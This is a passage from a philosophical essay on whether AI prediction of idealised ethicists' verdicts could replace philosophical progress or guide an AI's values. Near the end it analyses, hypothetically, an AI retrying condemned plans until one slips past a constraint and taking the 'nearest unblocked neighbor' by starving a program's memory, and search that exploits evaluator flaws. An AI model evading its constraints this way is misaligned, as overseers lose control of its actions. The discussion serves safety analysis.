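3. They define a hypothetical environment in which this simulated person has unlimited computing power and as much time as they like.
4. The simulated person eventually outputs a number, and the AI tries to make that number as high as possible.

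The number can depend on what the AI does, because someone with unlimited computing power could simulate the AI and choose a low number if it behaved badly. Nobody has to run the simulation; the AI only has to reason about what the number would be, just as we can conclude that it would be low if the AI tortured people.

The second step is hard because, as Christiano (2011) points out in *Hazards for formal specifications*, if the universe follows simple laws, the shortest description of a person's behaviour may be a description of the whole universe, from which we learn nothing about the person in particular. In *What is paul-boxing?*, he separates this step from the idea he considers more important, which is to define someone's values by what they would do in a favourable environment. A good verdict predictor could replace the simplest model without changing the rest of the proposal. In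 *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*, Leake and Persson write out the mathematics of a related scheme, in which the AI's goal depends on how a person would have answered a different question.

Readers raised problems with the environment too. One commenter under *Formalizing value extrapolation* suggested that a person locked in a box for life with a moral question might go mad or give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that, with unlimited computing power, the person would probably start by creating pleasant surroundings and a community of colleagues. But he added that the person would realise they were in a hypothetical situation, which might change their view of whether hypothetical people matter. Another reader worried that a person who controls everything around them could end up living a life of simulated pleasure and never answer.

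Another objection in that discussion is especially relevant to prediction. Suppose the AI's goal contains only a cryptographic hash of the brain data, a short code from which nobody can feasibly recover the original. The goal is mathematically the same, and we can still tell that torture would score badly, but the AI can learn this only by observing people, not from the definition. So a model's forecast of an idealised verdict can only be as good as its evidence about people now, however exactly the verdict is defined.

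### Whether idealised verdicts track the truth or create it

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. We can ask the same about ethicists. Well-informed ethicists might condemn deleting the digital mind because deletion is wrong, which would make their verdict evidence, or their verdict might be what makes deletion wrong. Firth, Lewis and Michael Smith defend versions of the second answer.

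The third premise of the argument, that the predicted verdicts are correct or the best guide available, needs different support in each case. If verdicts are evidence, its defender must show that reflection makes them more accurate. Suppose a share *c* of the ethicists' verdicts are correct beforehand, and reflection corrects a share *f* of the mistakes but spoils a share *g* of the correct verdicts. Accuracy improves only if

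(1 − *c*)*f* > *cg*

If ethicists start out right 60% of the time, and reflection corrects 80% of their mistakes while spoiling 5% of their correct verdicts, their accuracy rises to 89%. But if reflection corrects 10% and spoils 10%, their accuracy falls to 58%, because they started with more correct verdicts than mistakes. Nobody can measure either rate for moral questions. We know that learning the facts corrects some mistakes, and it is hard to see how an accurate report on the program could regularly mislead people. It is harder to justify confidence in reflection that adds no new facts, since Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that philosophers who had to think for longer were just as susceptible to order effects.

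If verdicts make the answer right, nobody has to show that ethicists are reliable, because the outcome of the right procedure is correct by definition. The difficulty is then defining the right people and procedure, and some definitions have ugly implications. Dale and Saad point out that some humans are sadists. A sadist could learn every fact, remove every inconsistency and still be a sadist. A theory that relies on each person's idealised attitudes would then imply that cruelty is right relative to him, unless full rationality would change what he wants, as Michael Smith hoped.

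It also matters whether the theory concerns what people would conclude or what follows from their values. On the constructivist view of Schwartz and Velasco (2019), a person ought to do something if that follows from their own evaluative attitudes. An ethicist might make the same logical mistake for a thousand years. A perfect forecast of her conclusion would include the mistake, so it would be wrong by this standard.

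An advocate can't consistently give both answers. If idealised verdicts are correct by definition, the procedure that produces them determines what is true. The advocate then can't defend a particular procedure as the one most likely to find the truth, because there is no truth beforehand to judge it by.

### Choosing the procedure

Some improvements are easy to justify. If the program's requests to stay running came from a script, nearly any sensible procedure would include telling the ethicists. It is harder to say whether other changes are improvements. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. She calls the conversion brainwashing now but would call it an insight afterwards, so it is unclear whether the ideal procedure includes reading the novel.

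She could decide by her present attitudes and leave the novel out. But present attitudes can conflict, and some people would choose never to learn anything that threatened their beliefs. Or she could use the procedure that her idealised self would endorse. This standard is circular and too easy to meet, because someone brainwashed into loving paperclips may also approve of the brainwashing.

Yudkowsky replies that the first procedure only has to be good enough to choose a better one, but he acknowledges that different starting procedures might settle on different final ones. Carlsmith considers another reply, that most plausible procedures may agree on enough. He doubts that any of his remotely plausible ideal selves would devote their lives to eating bricks, whatever else they disagreed about. This reply works well for ruling out terrible options, but it doesn't settle questions that still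 divide ethicists after they learn the facts. Designers would have to use philosophical judgment to choose a procedure for those questions, which the predictor was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Two philosophers and two arguments

Even after agreeing on the content of the procedure, designers must choose an order. Suppose that two philosophers, Ana and Ben, start with the same three verdicts:

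- It is wrong to kill a healthy dog painlessly.
- It is permissible to delete a spreadsheet.
- It is wrong to delete the digital mind.

Both think the digital mind asks to continue but has no experiences. They will each hear two arguments. One is for the experience principle, that ending something is wrong exactly when it takes away future experiences. The other is for the request principle, that ending something that asks to continue is wrong even if it has no experiences.

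They revise their views by the same rule. A principle gains a point for each of their current verdicts it explains, and loses a point for each current verdict or principle it contradicts. They adopt it if its total is above zero, and then abandon whatever it contradicts.

| | First argument | Second argument | Final verdict on deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Experience principle: 2 − 1 = 1, adopts it and gives up her verdict on the digital mind | Request principle: 0 − 1 = −1, rejects it | Permissible |
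| Ben | Request principle: 1 − 0 = 1, adopts it | Experience principle: 2 − 2 = 0, rejects it | Wrong |

The experience principle explains the verdicts on the dog and the spreadsheet, so Ana adopts it and gives up her verdict on the digital mind, which contradicts it. That was the only verdict that would have supported the argument about requests, which she hears later. Ben adopts the request principle first, and it later counts against the experience principle. Hearing both arguments again wouldn't change either of their minds. Each has reached a reflective equilibrium, and neither has made a mistake in applying the rule they share.

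They could avoid this by considering both arguments together before adopting anything. Ana's final position explains every verdict she still holds, but she has given up one of the original three. Ben's keeps all three but explains only one. The order of the arguments would no longer matter, but someone would have to decide whether it is worse to give up one verdict or to leave two unexplained.

Real philosophers don't revise their views by counting points, and they may go back to a verdict they once gave up. Nobody knows how often the order of arguments matters to a philosopher over a whole career. A designer could have a predictor simulate many orders. Ten arguments can be arranged in 3,628,800 ways, but a thousand random orders would be a reasonable sample. If 95% of the simulated orders ended with ethicists condemning deletion, order would be a minor worry. If the results split evenly,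 the AI could measure what Yudkowsky calls spread and would have good reason to postpone the deletion. But these figures would only be as reliable as the model's simulation of how philosophers respond to order.

### Verdicts from a very different self

A long enough process of reflection might turn an ethicist into someone she would barely recognise. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer, who wants to hunt well and become chief, with a computer scientist, who wants to know how a large random pattern in a mathematical game would develop. The same person might have become either, and it isn't obvious why the scientist's preferences should decide what is good for the hunter.

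David Sobel raised related problems in 1994 for theories that define a person's good by what a fully informed version of that person would want. To compare all the lives the person could lead, the informed version would need to know what each is like from the inside. But someone who remembers many other lives can't experience what it is like to know only one. The informed version might also see an ordinary life the way we see life after severe brain damage, and wish the actual person dead.

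Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This version wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrors, for reasons Carlsmith can't understand, and tells him that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith doesn't think the facts settle whether this being has seen something precious or gone wrong. He prefers to treat such versions of himself as advisers, and to take responsibility for deciding how far to defer to them.

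How serious this problem is depends on the answer to Socrates' question. If idealised verdicts are evidence of an independent truth, their remoteness alone is no objection. A physicist can be right even if most people can't understand her reasons. But if the verdicts are supposed to make something right for us, we need to explain why this particular being has that authority.

Designers could divide the reflection into small steps and have the person approve each one before taking it. That would rule out sudden conversions, but after fifty steps she might still reach a view she would have rejected at the start. Designers could also give her present self a veto over the final verdict. But a slaveholder in ancient Athens might have found the abolition of slavery as alien as Carlsmith finds the mirrors, and vetoed it. A procedure that keeps philosophers closer to their present views will also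 preserve more of their present mistakes.

### Scoring part of the procedure

Since nobody can observe the end of reflection, Christiano's *Implementing our considered judgment* suggests a way to score one step at a time. Suppose you have a few days to answer a question, and can put any other question to a machine *J* that answers immediately. Let R[*J*] be the answers you would give with the machine's help. The machine reflects your considered judgment if

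*J* = R[*J*]

so that a few more days of thought, with all its answers available, would change none of them.

Christiano would build the machine from a predictor. It answers 99% of questions by forecasting what you would say after days of thinking. For the other 1%, chosen at random, you actually do the thinking, and your answer becomes training data. If an AI asked ten thousand questions about digital minds, an ethicist would have to answer about a hundred of them. At three days each, she would work for 300 days to give researchers a hundred forecasts they could score. Another of his posts, *Humans Consulting HCH*, describes a similar arrangement in which a person consults a perfect imitation of herself, who can consult another imitation, and so on. He calls it the best precise model of a person's "enlightened judgment" so far, but also a pretty problematic one.

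The checks must use the kind of questions the predictor will actually face. Nearly all possible strings of text are meaningless, so a predictor tested on random strings could score 99.999% and still fail on every real question. Christiano proposes having the predictor also forecast which questions will come up, and drawing the checks from those.

It is harder to show that many good steps produce a good answer. If a conclusion depends on a hundred smaller judgments, and each independently has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is only 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰). Christiano hopes that careful checking would remove errors faster than it introduced them. The equation *J* = R[*J*] can also have bad solutions. In an extreme case, every answer might be a text so persuasive that whoever reads it gives the same text as their own answer. The equation would then hold, and the checks would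 find no errors.

### Forecasting changes of mind

A less ambitious test is to forecast how people's views will change after a debate or a month of study. In 2016, Chenhao Tan and colleagues studied a forum where people post an opinion and mark the replies that change their mind. Given two similar replies to the same post, one of which had changed the poster's mind, their models picked the successful one about two times in three. The models did little better than chance at predicting which people were open to persuasion. They relied on simple features of the text, so a current model could well do better. But the study only measured whether arguments persuaded members of the public, not whether they should have.

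Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer observed the effects of philosophical study more directly by assigning 1,332 university students to read and discuss philosophy about either eating meat or giving to charity. Afterwards, 43% of those who had studied meat agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of those who had studied charity. The meat group's purchases of meat on campus also fell. The experiment did not test forecasts, but a model could try to predict the result of a similar experiment before it is run.

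Suppose 70 of 100 professional ethicists call deletion wrong. After a month of study, 12 of them have changed to "permissible" and 4 others have changed to "wrong", so the share who call it wrong is now 62%. A model that predicted no change would be right about 84 of the 100 people, so researchers should judge a model mainly by whether it identifies the 16 who changed and the direction of each change.

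The same experiment could test whether the order of the arguments affects the ethicists' verdicts. Half of them would read the arguments against deletion first, and the other half would read them last. If 78% of one group and 46% of the other ended up calling deletion wrong, the average would still be 62%, but the verdicts would have depended heavily on the reading order. With 50 people in each group, a gap of up to about 20 points could be chance, so only a larger gap would be clear evidence of an order effect.

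Success over a month would be some reason to trust a forecast for a year, but much less for the end of reflection. Suppose the share falls from 70% to 62%, then to 58% and 56% in the following months. Each fall is half the previous one, and if that continued, the share would settle at 54%. But the falls might be shrinking because the ethicists are running out of known arguments. A new argument could start opinion moving again, in either direction, and no one could predict that from the first three months of data.

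## What philosophical progress requires beyond correct verdicts

The argument's fourth premise is that correct verdicts are what philosophical progress would have supplied. To test it, suppose the other premises hold, so that a model predicts exactly how philosophers would answer any question, and philosophers are right whenever nearly all of them agree. Whether anything is still missing depends on what counts as progress, which philosophers also disagree about.

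In *Thinking about Progress*, Dellsén, Lawler and Norton distinguish what constitutes progress from what only promotes it. A new telescope promotes progress in astronomy, but what astronomers learn with it constitutes the progress. Likewise, a model that predicts expert verdicts might help philosophers make progress without its predictions being progress themselves.

### Agreement on the truth

In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2014), David Chalmers measures progress by how far philosophers come to agree on correct answers to the big questions, such as how the mind relates to the body or whether we have free will. He counts other achievements as progress too, but thinks truth is the main aim of much of philosophy.

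By this measure, philosophy does badly compared with mathematics. In 1900, the mathematician David Hilbert listed 23 open problems. When Chalmers wrote, mathematicians had clearly solved about ten of them and partly solved seven. Almost none of the questions in Bertrand Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912) have come close to a settled answer. Chalmers allows that, if the recent trends are towards the truth, perhaps 10–20% more philosophers in 2009 than in 1809 had true beliefs about the big questions of 1809.

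He attributes the difference partly to how easily philosophers can deny each other's premises. Mathematicians start from axioms that hardly anyone rejects. An ethicist might argue that deleting the digital mind is wrong because it frustrates the program's desires, but an opponent can deny that the program has desires. Both then refine their positions and end up with a more sophisticated version of the same disagreement.

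A perfect predictor would predict these disagreements without reducing them, so philosophers would be as divided over moral realism as before. The ethicist could use the forecasts to find out which premise her opponents would reject, which might save years of correspondence, but she would still have to think of a better one. Philosophers might also come to agree more by deferring to the forecasts, but then they would be converging on the majority view, whether or not it was true.

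The philosophers Colin McGinn and Peter van Inwagen think that humans may not be intelligent enough to answer the big questions. Chalmers considers this possible, and suggests that more intelligent artificial beings might find the answers. A model that forecasts human verdicts perfectly can't find them, because it would repeat our failures.

### Growing knowledge

Timothy Williamson thinks philosophers, like other scientists, pursue knowledge. Chalmers cites Williamson's claim that we knew much more in 2004 than in 1964, and much more in 1964 than in 1924. Chalmers agrees, but thinks most of this knowledge concerns smaller matters, such as which theories are false and how particular arguments bear on their conclusions.

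Knowledge normally requires justification as well as truth. Dellsén, Lawler and Norton point out that this makes disagreement a bigger threat to progress. If equally able colleagues reject your view, you may no longer be justified in holding it, even if it is true. Some theories of justification deny this, for instance because they count any belief produced by a reliable process as justified.

A predictor's forecasts are directly about what philosophers think, but people can sometimes learn philosophy from them too. An engineer who has never studied philosophy could learn from a forecast that a lucky guess isn't knowledge, because philosophers know this and the forecast reflects their view. But the engineer could learn the same thing from an encyclopedia, and in both cases philosophers already had the knowledge.

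Herman Cappelen compares the search for philosophical truth to looking for a gold coin in a haystack. Once one of us has found the coin, we have found it. Dellsén, Lawler and Norton doubt that one person's discovery is enough for progress, which they think should belong to the whole community. Even if Cappelen is right, the predictor wouldn't help us identify the person who had found the truth. Suppose a single ethicist has worked out why deleting the digital mind is wrong. She is one of the 70% in the forecast, along with everyone who reached the same verdict for a bad reason. If she had instead worked out why it is permissible, she would be one of the 30%.

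### Better understanding

Dellsén, Firing and colleagues argue in *What Is Philosophical Progress?* that philosophers make progress when they put people in a position to understand something better. You understand a thing to the extent that you have an accurate and comprehensive picture of what it depends on, what depends on it, and what makes no difference to it. The theory that knowledge is justified true belief offers such a picture, since it implies that whether you know something depends only on whether it is true, whether you believe it and whether your belief is justified.

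A list of verdicts doesn't contain such a picture, even if every verdict is correct. An AI might learn from the list that it is wrong to delete the digital mind and permissible to delete a spreadsheet, but not which of the many differences between them matters.

An engineer could learn some of what the verdict depends on by changing the case and getting a new forecast each time. Suppose she describes the program by six features, such as whether it can suffer, whether it asks to continue and whether a backup exists. If each feature is either present or absent, the case has 64 versions (2⁶). Forecasts for all of them would show which features change ethicists' verdicts, alone or in combination. If the ethicists are right about all 64, she would learn how the wrongness of deletion depends on those six features, but not whether it also depends on a seventh that nobody has thought of.

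*Thinking about Progress* also describes an earlier definition of understanding as the ability to explain or predict something correctly. This definition is more favorable to the predictor, because if epistemologists' verdicts are correct, a perfect forecast of them also correctly predicts which beliefs count as knowledge. The forecast still wouldn't explain why those beliefs count. It is also debatable whether people who can look up a prediction have the ability themselves, since someone can use a calculator without being able to do long division.

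Dellsén and colleagues use the phrase "in a position to understand" because of a story by the philosopher Alexander Bird. In the story, Dr N. publishes a discovery in an obscure scientific field. Within a few years, everyone who read the paper has died or forgotten it. Later, Professor O. finds it in an index and uses it in her own research. It would be odd to say that the field lost its progress and then regained it, since anyone could have looked the paper up. A predictor might contain, somewhere among billions of numbers, an accurate account of what makes deletion wrong, but until someone can extract and publish that account, nobody can look it up as they could Dr N.'s paper.

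Unlike the knowledge account, this account doesn't count justification as part of progress, though Dellsén and colleagues think justification greatly promotes it. So if an AI published a true theory of consciousness that nobody was yet justified in believing, people would already be in a better position to understand consciousness.

The philosopher Helen Beebee proposes a different standard, which suits a predictor better. On her account, philosophers make progress by finding out which sets of views fit together and survive examination, regardless of which set is true. A predictor that captured how philosophers' views fit together could map the sets they have found so far. Dellsén and colleagues object that a theory of justice might fit all of someone's other views and still be too inaccurate to help make a society more just. The objection is even stronger if the theory will guide an AI.

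### New questions and distinctions

Justin Weinberg, who edits the philosophy site Daily Nous, has suggested that progress lies mainly in creating questions rather than in agreeing on answers. Dellsén, Lawler and Norton reply that a good new question helps bring about progress but is not itself progress. A distinction can itself be progress, because it lets people who had treated two things as one see that each depends on different factors, which makes their picture more accurate.

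A predictor answers only the question it is given. If an engineer asked about deleting the digital mind, it would forecast 70% without indicating that deleting the only copy may differ from deleting one of fifty. If the engineer drew that distinction and asked about each case separately, the forecasts might be 85% and 20%. Those forecasts would be valuable, but the philosophical contribution would be the engineer's distinction.

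### The predictor of 1962

Gettier's attack on the theory that knowledge is justified true belief shows how much can depend on such a contribution. Suppose that most epistemologists accepted the theory in 1962, as philosophers usually tell the story, and that engineers had trained a perfect predictor of their verdicts that year. The predictor would have forecast that a large majority would say knowledge is justified true belief. Its forecasts about ordinary cases would also have fitted the theory, such as the verdict that someone who looks at a working clock knows the time but someone who guesses doesn't.

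In 1963, Gettier published a three-page paper describing two people who have justified true beliefs but, as most readers agreed, lack knowledge. If the engineers had given their predictor one of these cases a year earlier, it might well have forecast that verdict. Epistemologists already knew how to use the word "know", and most would probably have denied that the woman with the stopped clock knows the time. The predictor would then have forecast that epistemologists accept both the theory that knowledge is justified true belief and a counterexample to it. Both forecasts would have been accurate, since epistemologists would have given both answers if asked separately.

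Russell had already published a suitable case in 1948. He described a man who reads the right time from a stopped clock, as an example of a true belief that isn't knowledge, but he didn't use it against the theory that Gettier attacked. The training data could therefore have included both the theory and the case, but somebody still had to test the theory against the case.

The engineers might have done this by brute force. They could have generated 100,000 short stories and asked the predictor, for each one, whether the main character's belief is true, whether it is justified and whether it is knowledge. Any story that got "yes", "yes" and "no" would be a possible counterexample. If one story in 10,000 had the right structure, a perfect predictor would find about ten. A predictor that also wrongly flagged 1% of the other stories would add about 1,000 false alarms, which a few philosophers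 could read in a week or two.

In *Philosophers Ought to Develop, Theorize About, and Use Philosophically Relevant AI*, Clay and Ontiveros imagine tools like this, which could trace the consequences of a philosopher's position, direct her to possible counterexamples, or answer questions such as "What would Philippa Foot say about this?". They think AI could affect philosophy as much as writing did. A verdict predictor would be a good component of such a tool, but the engineers of 1962 would have had no reason to run the search until they doubted the theory, or at least decided to test it.

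How much Gettier achieved depends on the account of progress. Chalmers counts his result as a typical small success, a widely accepted conclusion that a theory is false. Dellsén and colleagues think it improved people's understanding by showing that knowledge depends on more than justified true belief, and that a correct account of everything knowledge depends on would have improved that understanding further. The old theory was still probably closer to the truth than the view that knowledge is just true belief. The philosopher Gary Gutting compares it to the ideal gas law, which is accurate in ordinary conditions and breaks down in unusual ones. An AI guided by the predictor of 1962 would likewise have judged ordinary cases well, but the digital mind is an unusual case.

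### Dai's three-part model

In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, Wei Dai divides philosophical reasoning into proposing ideas, evaluating them and updating a hidden state. This division helps to explain what the predictor lacked.

| Part of the process | What happened around 1963 | What a model could learn it from |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing | Gettier thought of using such cases against the theory | A small number of examples, each unlike the others |
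| Evaluating | Readers judged that his characters lack knowledge and that the theory is false | Thousands of papers, replies and survey answers |
| Updating the hidden state | Epistemologists became alert to luck, and began to propose and judge theories differently | Only the later changes in what they wrote |

A verdict predictor mainly captures evaluation because it is trained on evaluations. Dai considers adding the rest by having a computer search possible arguments for the ones the predictor rates most highly. This has some chance of working, but Dai doesn't see how anyone could be confident that it wouldn't end in disaster.

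Searching for the arguments that an evaluator scores highest risks finding the evaluator's mistakes as well as good arguments. Suppose an argument's score is its real quality plus an error, and each follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest-scoring of a million arguments will then be about 6.9 points above average. About half of that will be error, but the argument will still be excellent. Now suppose one argument in 100,000 exploits a flaw in the evaluator and scores 10 points above average whatever its quality. About ten of the million arguments will do this, and one of them will almost certainly have the highest score.

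Leaving out the hidden state causes problems more slowly. An evaluator trained in 1962 wouldn't have learned to check whether a theory of knowledge counts lucky true beliefs as knowledge. It might have kept approving theories with this flaw for decades, while epistemologists learned to reject them quickly.

Dai wrote this in 2019, and the point about proposing ideas is now dated. Current models readily produce new arguments, and in mathematics they have found proofs that people had failed to find for generations. But a computer can check each step of a proof, so a model can make many bad attempts and keep the one that works. With a philosophical argument, someone must still judge whether it works. Bentham's Bulldog rates current models' answers to philosophical questions above most undergraduates' and somewhat below PhD students'.

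### A machine that can revise its answer

Dai's comparison of philosophy to a computer that can edit its own output also shows why such a process is hard to copy. To determine whether a given program will ever stop running, such a computer can print "no", run the program, and change the answer to "yes" if the program stops. Its final answer is always right, and it changes its answer at most once. But as long as the answer is "no", an observer can't tell whether it is final.

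Suppose engineers train a model on the answers the machine shows after an hour. The model learns to answer "no" for every program that runs longer than an hour. This matches its training data perfectly but is wrong for every program that stops on the second day. Similarly, philosophers' standard answer in 1962 was that knowledge is justified true belief, and nothing about the answer itself showed that it was temporary.

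Dai gives two reasons why training a model on such a machine's behavior may fail. The machine may have an internal state that nobody can observe. Also, unless the engineers already understand how the machine works, they have no good way to check that the model will eventually reach the same answers. The alternative is to protect the original machine, for example by slowing technological change while people continue to do philosophy.

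A commenter proposed to Dai that models of philosophy be checked against each other and against human reasoning they had not seen. In 1962, ten models trained on the literature would have passed this test, because they would all have endorsed the standard theory of knowledge, and so would a panel of epistemologists whose work they had never seen. Dai's reply about undiscovered classes of problem describes exactly this situation. Dai considered the proposal much riskier than either understanding philosophy as well as we understand mathematics or giving the best researchers a safe place to think without time pressure.

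Researchers could make the test harder by holding back later philosophy instead of other work from the same period. For example, they could train a model only on texts written before 1963, ask it for objections to the accepted theory of knowledge, and see whether it came up with anything like Gettier's cases. Repeating this for thirty historical turning points would give a rough estimate of how often models discover what people later discovered. This would partly answer Dai, because the model would have to find problems unknown when its training texts were written, but the test could never include a problem that people still haven't noticed.

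### Philosophy as a science

Dai's worries are less serious if philosophers work much as other scientists do. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* attributes to Williamson the view that philosophy differs from other sciences no more than they differ from each other. It isn't a natural science, but neither is mathematics. Epistemologists study knowledge itself rather than the word "knowledge", just as ornithologists study birds. Philosophy advances through small contributions from thousands of researchers, some great and some mediocre, rather than a series of visionary leaps.

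If so, an AI that could automate the other sciences could automate philosophy too, with thousands of copies working on small problems at the same time. Running many copies would be less useful if progress depended on a rare genius. The post nevertheless concludes, without much confidence, that Dai is more likely to be right than Williamson.

Williamson says in *Model-Building as a Philosophical Method* that most natural scientists study messy, complex systems and make much of their progress by building better models, although people tend to picture scientific progress as the discovery of new laws of nature. Stoljar quotes his conclusion that philosophers have made much progress of the same kind.

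Epistemologists often represent beliefs as exact probabilities. Nobody's beliefs are that precise, but the model helps explain how confidence in two claims limits confidence in both together. If you are 90% confident of one claim and 80% confident of another, your confidence that both are true should be between 70% and 80%. An AI could plausibly build and test such models by choosing simplifying assumptions, deriving their consequences and comparing them with cases.

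A verdict predictor models philosophers, not knowledge or wrongness, so Williamson's view doesn't support the proposal even if he is right. Predicting physicists' opinions would not be a sensible way to automate physics. Likewise, if AIs can do philosophy as they do other sciences, designers should have them study digital minds and what we owe them, rather than predict how philosophers would answer a survey about them.

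Chalmers's comparison with mathematics is still a problem for the optimistic conclusion. When an AI can check its proofs, it can turn unreliable reasoning into reliable results. In many sciences, experiments provide a similar but slower check. Philosophers can test whether an argument is valid, but people can still deny its premises. Philosophy could therefore be a science in Williamson's sense and still be one of the last to be automated.

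### Grading the reasoning

Under some proposals, AIs would do philosophy and someone would judge how well they reason. Bentham's Bulldog proposes an "escalating ladder", in which philosophers grade the first AIs and each generation of AIs then grades the next. The plan relies on the fact that good philosophy is easier to recognise than to produce. For example, many philosophers can tell that Derek Parfit's work is excellent, though few could have written it.

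Graders find it hard to reward skill and ignore whether they agree with the conclusion. Philosophers could easily overrate essays that support their own views, as readers of the death penalty studies did. Their verdicts would then influence the first generation of AIs through the grades, and every later generation would inherit that influence. Designers could test for this bias by giving graders pairs of essays that argue equally well for opposite conclusions, if they could establish that the essays were equally good.

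Human graders are also inconsistent. In the comments on Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy*, Matthew Braham describes having Claude mark 49 answers to an ethics exam question, using model answers from his lectures. He concluded that it did better than he had. He had been generous to neat handwriting and had gone through lenient and harsh spells as he tired. This is some evidence that AIs can be good graders, but nobody has model answers for the higher rungs of the ladder.

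Bentham's Bulldog admits that the ladder might not lead to the truth. The ideal Kantian and the ideal utilitarian might reason equally well, in which case better reasoning would never decide between them. As a safeguard, Bentham's Bulldog suggests building several ladders and trusting the answers on which they converge. This works only to the extent that the ladders are independent, and ladders that all start from the same philosophers would share the same blind spots.

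The researcher Carl Shulman has proposed a plan that Bentham's Bulldog considers arguably the most promising. Developers would train many superintelligent AIs, each with a different "epistemic constitution", or set of principles for forming beliefs. The AIs might differ in how much weight they give intuitions, how far they prefer simple theories to ones that fit the data closely, or whether they trust judgments about cases more than general principles. Developers would test all of them on questions with checkable answers, in mathematics, physical science and forecasting, so they wouldn't need philosophers as graders. They would then put philosophical questions to the AIs that did best.

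Testing AIs on questions with checkable answers would probably eliminate a lot of bad reasoning. An AI that was overconfident, or that invented complicated excuses for failed predictions, would make mistakes that developers could count. But two AIs could reason identically except that one gives great weight to intuitions about the wrongness of particular acts and the other gives them none. They would score the same in mathematics and weather forecasting and might still disagree about deleting the digital mind. Developers can't use the tests to choose between constitutions that differ only on matters the tests don't cover. Bentham's Bulldog recognises that moral questions may require the right starting intuitions, but hopes that training a superintelligence would at least remove familiar human biases, such as neglecting the scale of a problem.

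They think there is about a 60% chance that AIs could in principle discover the right answers to important moral questions, and that even if AIs failed, they would probably get closer to those answers than humans. Their main reason is that people seem to know some philosophical truths even though evolution selected only for survival and reproduction, whereas developers can aim for philosophical skill directly. A sceptic about philosophical knowledge would deny that people know such truths, but would also have no reason to train an AI on philosophers' verdicts.

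### A competition for AI philosophers

The first AI Philosophy Competition is a small test of what AIs can already do. Its organisers, Zachary Goodsell and Elliott Thornley, invited entrants to submit up to three essays on any philosophical topic by 31 October 2026. AI had to write most of each essay, though people could guide it, and entrants had to explain their methods. The judges include Chalmers, Cappelen and Hilary Greaves. Forethought is funding prizes of $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000, plus $5,000 for creative methods. The organisers expect to announce the results at the end of January 2027.

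An excellent winning essay would show that AI, with some human help, can produce work that leading philosophers admire. It would be better evidence of philosophical ability than a high score for predicting survey answers, because the AI would have had to propose something. The methods reports may help show how much the human guidance contributed. But the competition has no human-written essays for comparison, so it can't show whether AIs write better philosophy than people. The judges could also admire an argument for a false conclusion.

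### Whether it matters who wrote an argument

Eric Schwitzgebel thinks philosophy journals should reject AI-written submissions. Daily Nous reports his argument that readers have limited time and expertise, so they need what he calls "evidence about evidence". An article gives reasons for a view, and knowing that an expert wrote it gives readers evidence that those reasons are worth studying. He doesn't deny that a sound argument is sound whoever produced it.

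Schwitzgebel also thinks that experts choose words with a sensitivity they couldn't fully explain. Someone checking an AI's draft tends to accept a word that is nearly right, whereas someone writing from scratch has to think about which word to use. So an expert's approval of an AI's text is weaker evidence than the expert's own writing. Still, Schwitzgebel doesn't want philosophers to reject every use of language models in their writing.

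Dale Miller objected in the comments that publication in a leading journal already gives readers strong evidence of a paper's quality, so they hardly need to know whether a person wrote it. That seems right for readers, but the journals' reviewers still have the same problem, and AI can produce submissions much faster than reviewers can read them. Another commenter, Eli Alshanetsky, worried that journals can't reliably enforce a rule requiring human authorship. Editors would have to rely on authors' honesty or their own suspicions, and might end up favoring people they already trust.

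Braham asked whether an AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis would not be worth reading. It would be, but a computer can check a proof, so mathematicians have much less need for evidence that its author is reliable. His other example, a convincing answer to why there is consciousness at all, is less like this because readers would have to judge for themselves whether the answer was right. AIs may become good at convincing readers before they become good at answering such questions correctly.

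Schwitzgebel's argument also depends on his claim that human experts think better than language models, which may stop being true. If philosophers repeatedly found that a particular AI's arguments were worth studying carefully, its name would become evidence of quality too. Until then, a verdict predictor could help readers choose what to study by predicting which AI-written arguments philosophers would value after studying them. It would work best for arguments that resemble ones philosophers already value. It might be less reliable for a paper like Gettier's, which was three pages long, came from an author who had published very little, and attacked a theory that most of its readers accepted.

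## Training an AI's values on predicted verdicts

A reader who uses predicted verdicts to choose which papers to study wastes an afternoon if a prediction is wrong. An AI whose values depend on the predictions could do far more damage, and how much depends on how it uses the predictions.

### An adviser, a constraint or a score

The company with the digital mind on its server could use a predictor as an adviser, a constraint or a score. As an adviser, the predictor gives the operators a forecast to weigh along with everything else they know. As a constraint, it blocks any action that it predicts, say, more than half of ethicists would condemn, and the AI chooses freely among the rest. As a score, it ranks every action by how favorably it predicts ethicists would judge it, and the AI takes the highest-ranked one.

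An adviser can be fairly inaccurate and still useful. If the forecast is 70% and ethicists would split 60–40, the operators still learn that deletion is controversial. They can also ignore an obviously absurd forecast, at least until they get used to following forecasts without reading them.

A constraint has to be accurate about the actions the AI is likely to propose. Suppose it fails to block 2% of the actions ethicists would condemn. If the AI happens to propose 50 such actions in a year, about one will get through. But suppose the AI has a goal that 50 different condemned plans would serve, and it keeps trying until one passes. If the constraint's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one plan passes is 64% (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). Blocking a plan may also push the AI towards the most similar plan that isn't blocked, which AI safety researchers call the "nearest unblocked neighbor"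 problem. For example, an AI that is forbidden to delete a program could reduce the program's memory until the program can no longer run.

Constraints can also block too much. If most ethicists would condemn deleting the program, and most would also condemn turning away a hospital's records, an AI with a full server has no permitted action left.

A score used to choose actions has to be accurate for whichever action scores highest. It also has to measure the right thing, and the share of ethicists who approve of an act doesn't measure how much good the act does. Perhaps 99% would approve of returning a lost pen and 85% of building a malaria clinic on land that a few families would have to leave. An AI that maximised approval would return the pen rather than build the clinic. The designers could fix this by training the predictor on ethicists' ratings of how good each act is, but the AI would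 still choose the action with the highest predicted rating, which causes other problems.

### Why the highest score misleads

Let *V* be how good an action really is, compared with an average action, and let *e* be the predictor's error. The predicted score is

*S* = *V* + *e*

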